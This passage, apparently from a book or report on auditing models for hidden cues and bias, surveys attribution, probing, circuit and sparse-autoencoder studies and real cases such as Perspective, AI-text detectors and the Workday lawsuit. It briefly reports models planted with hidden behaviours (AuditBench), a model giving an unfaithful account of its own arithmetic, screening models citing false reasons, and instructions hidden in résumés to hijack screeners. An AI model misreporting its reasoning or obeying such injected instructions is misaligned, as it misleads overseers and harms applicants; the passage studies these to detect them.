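An evaluator who has a model's parameters can use gradients instead of altered copies. A word enters a neural network as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. The gradient can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

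A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, and averaging the gradient on the way to the real input:

score = (x − b) × average gradient between b and x

With b = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output. For text, the baseline might be a list of zeros or a placeholder token, and the choice can change the scores considerably.

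Influence functions trace an answer to the training data by estimating how much each training example affected the model's loss on a particular test input, then ranking the examples. If the most influential examples for a husky labelled "wolf" were all pictures of snow, a developer might suspect that the model had relied on the background.

### Planting a cue to test the tools

Attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which four common methods scored the words of a film review for the same BERT classifier. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names would not know which method to trust.

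Bastings and colleagues solved this by deciding in advance what the model would use. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data, inserted them into copies of real examples, and labelled those copies by the tokens alone. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In the harder versions, the label depended on two tokens appearing together or on their order. Adding the altered copies made the training set 20% larger.

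Models trained on this mixture correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new examples with planted tokens. Models trained on the original data got 50% right, which is chance, so the other words were no help. The researchers could therefore be confident that the first group used the planted tokens, and they checked whether each method ranked those tokens highest. They did this for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, across three datasets and three kinds of cue.

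| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 87–100% | 37–100% |
| Gradient, average of its numbers | 34–46% | 20–60% |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros | 29–59% | 67–100% |
| Integrated gradients from a placeholder token | 47–99% | 71–100% |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 59–100% | 66–100% |

The first two methods use the same gradient and differ only in how they reduce its values to a single score. Averaging lets positive and negative values cancel out, which may be why the method that averages missed most of the planted tokens in BERT. Success on an easy cue also did not reliably predict success on harder ones. LIME found at least 98% of the single tokens in BERT, but only 59 to 88% of the tokens in the two-token cues.

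These figures come from one training run per model, and the planted tokens were perfectly reliable, unlike most natural cues. They still show that a method can fail even when the cue is simple and the model certainly uses it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that asking people to mark the important words can't replace such a test, because people mark the words that ought to matter, and the model may use others.

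### When nobody knows which cue to look for

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to check, but developers usually do not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every image of one class.

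They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if every cue moved less than 10%. They then compared the explanations for the two groups of models.

Four gradient-based methods could highlight the tag in images that contained it, but they did poorly at revealing reliance on the blur. When the images had no tag, the explanations did not clearly distinguish the faulty models from normal ones. The methods also highlighted the tag for normal models, which did not use it, so a viewer could wrongly conclude that the tag had affected those models' decisions. On a scale where 1 means that the highlighted area exactly matches the tag, the explanations for normal models scored 0.41 to 0.81.

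The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious cues and did not tell the other. Participants saw predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which highlights parts of the image; TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output; or influence functions, which show training images. The table gives median ratings.

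| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject a faulty model, and only when they knew what to look for. SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 even when people had no warning, so they may have caused some doubt, but the conclusion is fair because a rating of 3 is neutral. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they do not help anyone choose between them.

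The students who looked at wolves saw the two mistakes that separated the animal from the background, an advantage these participants lacked. An explanation of an ordinary, correct prediction may highlight both the animal and the snow, and a viewer can easily take it as confirmation that the model works.

Software can reduce the need to know the cue beforehand. The program by Ravuru and Srivastava has a language model read batches of training examples, without their labels, and propose patterns that should not matter. The language model writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so the program can count exactly how many texts match. This widens the search, but only to patterns that the language model proposes.

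### Attribution in newer language models

More recent studies confirm that attribution can work for language models when the evaluator specifies which features are suspect. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of attribution methods on hate-speech detection, using models that ranged from BERT to Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. For each comment that mentioned a race, gender or religion, they measured how much the model's predicted probability of toxicity changed when they replaced the group with others. For example, if a comment about Muslims gets a probability of 0.70 and the versions about Christians and Jews get 0.50 and 0.40, the unfairness score is the difference between 0.70 and the average of the other two, or 0.25.

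The best attribution methods tended to score the group word highly in comments where replacing it made a large difference. They identified biased predictions better than asking a language model did. As in the tests by Bastings and colleagues, averaging the gradient's numbers worked much worse than measuring its size. However, the scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

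The most successful method for BERT was to delete the group word and see how the output changed, which is nearly the same experiment as replacing the word. An evaluator who already has a list of group words can replace them directly, as the audits of job applications did. For that evaluator, attribution mainly saves effort, and it doesn't solve the problem of attributes missing from the list.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It argues that a faithful attribution must predict how the model's output changes when the input changes, and that the changed inputs must resemble those the model saw in training. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe the effect of tiny changes, whereas people want to know what happens when a word is absent. Deleting words fails the second because a model may react oddly to broken text.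 Developers can address this second problem by including texts with hidden words in training, but someone who receives a finished model can't.

Wang and colleagues left out reasoning models because the attribution scores pointed mainly to the reasoning the model had just written, not to the comment. Those scores may be correct, but the evaluator still has to find out what produced the reasoning.

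### What a probe can show

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. As text passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the text, such as an applicant's gender, from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information.

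The model may not use the information a probe finds. An employer can notice an applicant's gender and ignore it, and a model's activations can likewise contain facts that have no effect on a particular answer. The probe is also a separately trained classifier, so its success does not show that any later layer of the model extracts the same information.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 models to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. They then tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence, such as "The cats sleep", a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "The cats sleeps". Models with more accurate probes did not do significantly better on these pairs overall.

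For some of the hardest pairs, the researchers checked whether the probe had found the one grammatical link that decided the answer. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40 to 60% of cases. A probe for word meanings, unrelated to grammar, predicted results on one of the grammar tests well, so a single strong correlation is weak evidence. With 32 models, the study could have missed a modest relation, but its results don't support using a probe's accuracy to predict what a model will do.

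### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher can change it inside the model and observe the output. The usual method runs the model on two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and copies one activation from the second run into the first. The effect of an activation a is

effect = m(x, with a from x′) − m(x)

where x and x′ are the inputs and m measures the behaviour of interest, here log P("are") − log P("is"). Suppose that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.4 and "are" 0.1, so m is −1.39. If copying one activation from "The teachers" makes both probabilities 0.2, m becomes 0 and the effect is 1.39. Nothing else in the first run has changed, so this activation must influence the choice of verb.

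Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) combined this method with a planted cue in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after placing one actor's name in a few positive reviews and another's in a few negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but putting the negative-review actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the positive-review actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

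The researchers then replaced activations with those recorded when the same reviews contained a neutral name. A few attention heads, parts of a network that carry information from one word to another, accounted for most of the direct effect on the label. These heads gave the planted names more weight than other names and pushed the output towards a label based on the name alone.

Eshuijs and colleagues tested how much of the shortcut they had located by copying the relevant activations for the "bad" actor into reviews that contained a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11 points, compared with 19.5 points when the reviews contained the actor's name. They had therefore found part of the mechanism, which accounted for little more than half of the shortcut's effect.

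### Removing features by hand

Single activations are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers can often name a feature from the texts in which it is most active. The sum only approximates the activations, and in the small model that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it left out 1 to 15% of their variation.

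Marks and colleagues used these features to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. They based the classifier on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, and trained it to identify people's occupations from professional biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could get every example right by using gender alone. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It got more answers right than wrong, but its answers followed gender much more closely than occupation.

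The researchers' software estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and returned 67 features. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words whose probability it affected, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the occupation, including some that promoted language associated with women. The researchers set those 55 features to zero. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

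| Classifier | Answer matches the occupation | Answer matches the gender | Accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time, so the removal eliminated nearly all of the dependence. The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no examples of male nurses or female professors, which other methods usually need. Removing 55 individual neurons worked much less well, with 41.5% accuracy in the worst group, even though the researchers chose those neurons using the balanced data.

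This is one of the strongest results for inspecting internals, because the benefit appeared in the classifier's answers, not just in a plausible description. The reviewer did not need a list of suspected cues, and needing such a list was the main obstacle in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. But the researchers knew that gender was the unwanted cue, and gendered language is easy to recognise. A reviewer might keep a feature for a less obvious sign of gender, such as the names of women's colleges. The experiment also used a very small model and only two occupations.

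Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned this experiment into one of eight automatic tests in *SAEBench*, which they ran on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders that did better on the usual measures of quality were not reliably better at practical tasks, and simpler methods did better than the autoencoders on several of the tests. Features can also unexpectedly miss some of the cases they seem to cover. A feature for words that start with S might be active for 95% of such words but inactive for the rest because other features represent them instead. Removing a feature that seems to represent gender could therefore leave some of the gender information behind.

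Deciding which features matter also requires attribution, which has known weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested methods of attribution to GPT-2's features. When they inserted words expressing a sentiment, the methods ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted such words, the figure was 52%, hardly better than chance. A tool with this weakness could fail to show that an applicant was rejected because of something missing from the application.

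### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Interventions have also revealed unexpected methods behind correct arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that several language models relied on a small share of their neurons, each acting as a separate rule of thumb, rather than on a general procedure like the one taught in school. A neuron might respond when a number in the problem falls within a certain range and raise the probability of the answers that fit. Many such rules together usually favour the right answer, though none is enough to solve a problem alone.

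*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

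The description was unfaithful, but the method was not necessarily bad. Combining an estimate with an exact last digit always gives the right sum if the estimate is accurate enough. Either one alone would be a poor basis for an answer. Whether the method deserves trust depends on how far it works beyond the numbers the model was trained on, and finding that out requires testing it on other numbers.

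### Whether a circuit is the real mechanism

A circuit is a set of connected parts that produces a behaviour. Researchers usually argue that they have found one by showing that the behaviour suffers without these parts and survives without the others. Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

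Researchers tested five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. When they built circuits from large parts (attention heads and the blocks that process each word separately), a median of 89% of the parts for one example belonged to the task's common circuit. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, so the parts were important for nearly everything the model did.

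Circuits built from single neurons had the opposite problem. Disabling them harmed their own task much more than others, but a median of only 4% of the neurons for one example belonged to the common circuit. These figures come from one of two methods for finding circuits. The other gave similar results, though its gap for the large parts was 5.4 points instead of 0.7.

The two methods also disagreed about which parts mattered. The overlap between two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task scored 0.23, while circuits that one method found for different tasks scored 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the result more than the choice of task did.

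The score that researchers use to compare circuits may also be misleading. To test a circuit, they replace the signals from the rest of the model with zeros, averages or signals from another prompt, and measure how close the output stays to the original. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that the circuit then receives inputs it would never get in normal use. One circuit may score higher than another because it copes better with these inputs, even if it describes the intact model less accurately.

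Researchers compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13 to 24% of the pairs, the circuit with the better standard score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. The results depended heavily on what replaced the original signals. On a task about completing a range of years, the worse of two altered circuits had the better score in 4% of pairs when the replacements were signals from other prompts, and in 53% when they were zeros. In that 53%, the circuit with the better score was on average 26 points worse. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 cases the researchers had selected.

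These objections do not discredit every circuit. Geng and colleagues found that a published circuit for predicting which of two people a sentence will name next gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts. Their standard for judging which circuit is better also involves replacing signals, so it doesn't measure the intact model directly. The repair by Marks and colleagues did not require a complete or unique circuit, because the balanced biographies tested its result independently. The objections are more serious when someone concludes from only a circuit and its high score that a model does not use a certain cue.

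### Finding hidden behaviour in larger models

Researchers now apply the planted-cue idea to whole behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user or secret political loyalties. Asking a model about its planted behaviour does not reveal it. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can measure how much each tool helps.

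Tools that inspect a model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only send the model varied prompts and read its answers. Models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents were also easier to investigate than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool that helps find planted behaviours may not help find natural ones, because planted behaviours come from narrow additional training. The same limitation applies to the invented tokens and the actors' names. Planted cues can prove that a tool misses something, but a tool that finds all of them may still miss a cue that a model picked up from ordinary text. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures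 that tests of behaviour miss.

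## Cases from systems in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on tasks that researchers designed. Evidence from systems in use is valuable because the mistakes affect real people, but outsiders often can't examine the systems. Each case raises three separate questions: whether the output was wrong, whether anyone knew what it was based on, and who could have found out beforehand.

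### Filters for toxic comments

Websites use toxicity filters to hide abusive comments or send them to a moderator. Google's filter Perspective, released in 2017, scores a text by how likely readers are to find it toxic. Users soon noticed that "I am a man" scored 20% and "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%. Readers can tell that the second score is wrong.

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Google explained errors of this kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. In their training data, taken from discussions between Wikipedia editors, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, mostly because people used it as an insult. A comment with the word was therefore six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, so a filter could lower its loss by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. The researchers put different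 identity terms into otherwise identical sentences and confirmed that the scores changed with the term.

The cause of these errors is therefore well understood. Google could have found them before release by running the same test with a list of identity terms, and outsiders could do so once they had access to the filter.

Dialect is a harder case because the labels themselves may be wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%. The researchers also trained classifiers on public collections of labelled tweets, one of which flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in language more typical of white users.

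These error rates take the annotators' labels as correct. But annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect or its author's likely race, so some of the original labels were probably mistakes. A test with labels from the same source would not reveal these mistakes, so a developer would have had to ask people who know the dialect.

Later tests found other errors of this type. HateCheck, a challenge set that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, includes comments that quote hateful language to condemn it. Perspective wrongly flagged most of them. A filter with this weakness can silence people who object to abuse.

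### Detectors of machine-written text

Schools and universities use detectors to find out whether a language model wrote a student's essay. Many detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave each word before seeing it. If every word had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and if every word had a probability of 0.1, it is 10. Language models tend to choose probable words, so a detector treats low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. People who write in a second language may also choose common words, because they know fewer rare ones.

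In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors misclassified 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. All seven misclassified 18 of the TOEFL essays.

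The researchers then tested the suspected cue by changing the essays' vocabulary. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-alarm rate fell to about 12%. When they had it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose to about 57%. ChatGPT edited both sets, so its involvement can't explain why one rate fell and the other rose. The vocabulary changes can explain both results, which is good evidence that the detectors were reacting to simple vocabulary.

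The size of the gap is less certain, because the sample was small and the two groups differed in age and essay topic as well as in native language. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported later in 2023 that in its own test the detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of texts by English learners and 1.3% of texts by native speakers, if the texts had at least 300 words. Researchers at the testing organisation ETS also found no bias against non-native speakers when they trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The unfairness therefore depends on the detector, and perhaps on whether it was trained on essays like the ones it is used to check.

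Even a detector that treats all groups of students alike can wrongly flag many of them. OpenAI reported that its detector recognised 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. The detector would flag 26 of these and 81 of the other 900, so about three quarters of the flagged students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

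A vendor can find such errors before release by testing its detector on essays whose authors it knows, but a teacher with a single flagged essay usually can't, since the student may have no way to prove who wrote it.

### Summaries of care records

Social workers in England have begun using language models to summarise long case notes, and what they read about a person's needs can affect how much care that person gets. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman copied the real records of 617 older people from a London council and changed the gender in each copy. Language models then produced 29,616 pairs of summaries.

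Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men than for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the woman's described her as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women.

Gender therefore influenced Gemma's summaries. Rickman did not measure whether anyone received less care, and councils had not disclosed which models they were using. A council could have run the same test on its own records before buying a system. A social worker who saw only one summary of each person would have been unlikely to notice the pattern.

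### Amazon's résumé screener

In October 2018, Reuters revealed Amazon's experimental hiring tool, drawing on interviews with five people familiar with the project. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, it had learned from a decade of the company's hiring data. Reuters reported that it marked down the names of women's colleges and the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

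Amazon's engineers noticed by 2015 that the company's recruiting tool did not treat men and women equally. They made it neutral to certain words but could not be sure it would not discriminate based on others, and the company later disbanded the team. Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely solely on them, whereas Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

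The case is therefore strong evidence that such a tool can learn to use an applicant's sex. It is weak evidence of harm, because nobody has published how many women the tool rated too low or whether any of them lost a job because of it. The company that developed the tool found the fault, but only its own staff were in a position to do so.

### The lawsuit against Workday

Workday sells recruiting software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, in some cases within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that his résumé could reveal his race because it lists Morehouse College.

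*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed tools. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at qualifications, that they "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics", and that its customers keep full control of hiring. Even if this is true, the tools could still discriminate through indirect signs of those characteristics, as Amazon's tool did when it picked up applicants' sex from the names of their colleges. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in June 2026 the judge also let one plaintiff pursue a claim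 that screening tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave. The judge ruled only on whether she could make the claim, not on whether it was true.

The case against Workday is proceeding on a theory of disparate impact, which concerns practices that seem neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. They don't have to prove that Workday intended to discriminate. In principle they could win without knowing how the software calculates a match, but they need data on who received which result.

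A May 2025 discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the plaintiffs asked which groups the people in Workday's bias-testing data belonged to. Workday replied that no such data existed, and the court accepted this.

A year later the same court refused to give the plaintiffs the bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. The court also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data.

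More than 15,000 people have joined the age claims in the hiring case against Workday. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

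Workday also notes that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If this is accurate, a rejection by itself is poor evidence that the software was at fault, but the matching outcomes don't clear the software either. Suppose a tool lowered older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. Nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence from both sets of employers, and only a comparison of interview rates would show the difference.

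The same caution applies to Mobley's own rejections. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, report more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, about one in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would get no offers by chance alone. Among so many applicants, this would happen to some people without any discrimination. The chances also vary between jobs, and whatever weakens one of a person's applications probably weakens the others.

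A hearing on whether the claims can proceed as group actions is set for 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone. Workday and its customers could have measured this beforehand because between them they had the software and the applications, whereas a single applicant sees only a rejection.

### Whether screening models pick the better candidate

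A resume-screening tool can pass a bias audit and still choose badly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of the choices. They suspect that many employers use general-purpose language models for screening without adapting them.

The researchers collected 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé for each that met exactly the stated requirements. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. In each pair, one candidate had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more. The models under test could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The table shows how often six of the nine models chose the stronger candidate. The ranges cover results for résumés written by two different models.

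| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a person then reads both résumés. Two models with similar scores can differ greatly in how often they pick the weaker candidate. On software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B chose the stronger candidate in 72% of pairs and declined to choose in 26%, so it picked the weaker one in only about 2%. Llama 3.1 8B chose the stronger candidate in 74% of pairs but picked the weaker one in about 14%.

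When two candidates had the same qualifications, the right response was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time, but Gemma 3 12B only 37%. Some models wrote that the candidates were equal and then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar.

These tests are easier than most real decisions, in which each candidate has strengths the other lacks. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average when the researchers used anonymised real résumés from an internet forum. The models are also older than those available in late 2026, and larger and newer models generally did better.

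Roy and colleagues used a similar method in November 2026, with newer open-weight models and 14 jobs in India. Their results depended heavily on what they asked the model to produce. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 without three of the required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones added. But when they asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, its answer was yes for every version. An employer using the yes-or-no question would not have noticed that the model could distinguish between the résumés.

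Asking for a list of the qualifications present did not always help. The models reliably detected added qualifications, but they caught between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of missing requirements. Order mattered so much that two of the four models chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first.

An applicant can also deliberately give a screening model a wrong reason by hiding an instruction to it in the résumé. Roy and colleagues found that clearly separating the résumé text from the employer's instructions, and stating who may change the rules, could reduce the success rate of such attacks from about 96% to below 6%. None of these systems was a commercial product, so employers can use the results to decide what to test for, but not to estimate how often these failures occur in real hiring.

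### Why field evidence is thin

Applicants usually don't know whether software assessed them. In the Workday case, the judge had to order the company to list the customers that had enabled its AI features, HR Dive reports. Castleman and colleagues found no reliable figures on how many organisations use unadapted language models for hiring, which they attribute to business secrecy. The ruling on privilege may add to the secrecy. Maatman and colleagues, who write for company lawyers, advise firms to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay protected from disclosure, which can leave the public with no evidence even when a company tests its software thoroughly.

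The known cases are also unrepresentative. Anyone could type a sentence into Perspective and publish the score, whereas Amazon's tool became known because insiders spoke to a reporter. Faults that are hard to see, or that affect people without access to lawyers or journalists, are less likely to become known. But lists of incidents can also include unproven harms. The machine-written summary of the OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, refers to "ongoing harm caused by algorithmic bias", although the court had ruled only that the claims could proceed. Counting such entries can't show how common discrimination is.

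Even with full access, an investigator often lacks the correct answers. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, hires the 20 people its software ranks highest, and finds that 18 of them do well. Nobody knows how the other 980 would have done, and 100 of them may have been better candidates. Expert opinion is an imperfect substitute. Roy and colleagues deliberately built differences into their résumés, yet when 15 specialists checked them, average agreement with the intended ranking was 81%.

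People and software usually make these decisions together. Workday argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, so responsibility would have to be settled job by job. But a recruiter who reads only the 50 highest-ranked of 500 applications has left the other 450 decisions to the software. Recommendations can also influence decisions about the applications people read. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the choices of people reviewing résumés. Records of who was hired aren't enough to separate the two influences unless the employer also keeps the software's ranking and notes which applications a person opened.

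## What attempts at repair show

A repair can also show what a model was relying on. If a developer removes a suspected cue and the model's mistakes change as reliance on the cue would predict, the model was probably using it. Marks and colleagues found such evidence when they removed gender features from their profession classifier. They changed a finished model, which is a more direct test than training a new one, as most repairs do. Two training runs can produce models that use different cues, so retraining mainly shows which cues models tend to learn from the original data. A failed repair is weaker evidence because the method may not have worked.

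### Rewriting the examples

One repair changes the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers rewrote film reviews to reverse the verdict without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed a film's "worst ever" scene to its "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The workers had no reason to change words such as "horror" and "romantic", so across the original and rewritten reviews these words appear equally often with both verdicts. Other workers rewrote NLI pairs from SNLI. The study cost $10,778 and covered about 2,400 reviews and 9,100 pairs.

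After training on 3,400 original reviews, a simple word-based classifier correctly labelled 85% of new original reviews but only 54% of rewritten ones. The same kind of classifier, trained on equal numbers of originals and rewrites, scored 84% on originals and 87% on rewrites. The first classifier must therefore have relied heavily on words that the rewriting left in place.

The same group of workers rewrote the training and test reviews, so the second classifier may also have learned their writing habits. BERT distinguished original reviews from rewritten ones 77% of the time. The benefit was smaller on reviews from other sources, which are a fairer test. Adding rewrites raised BERT's accuracy from 80% to 85% on Amazon reviews and from 85% to 89% on Yelp reviews.

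In natural language inference, a classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 60% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs. It scored 44% when most of the 8,300 training pairs were rewrites, where always giving the most common label would score 35%. With the same change in training data, BERT, which saw both sentences, scored 4 points lower on ordinary SNLI items and 12 points higher on rewritten ones. Its 67% on the rewritten items was also higher than the 64% it reached after training on 500,000 original pairs.

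Rewriting training examples can also teach a model to ignore good evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when editors change only some of the relevant features. Suppose a review calls a film "gripping" and "superbly acted", and the editor changes only "gripping" to "dull". "Superbly acted" now appears in one positive and one negative review, so it looks as uninformative as the genre word "horror".

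### Discounting what the cue predicts

If the developer already knows the cue, a method called product of experts can use the original data. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small model that sees only the cue. They then train the main model while multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label:

combined probability ∝ p × b

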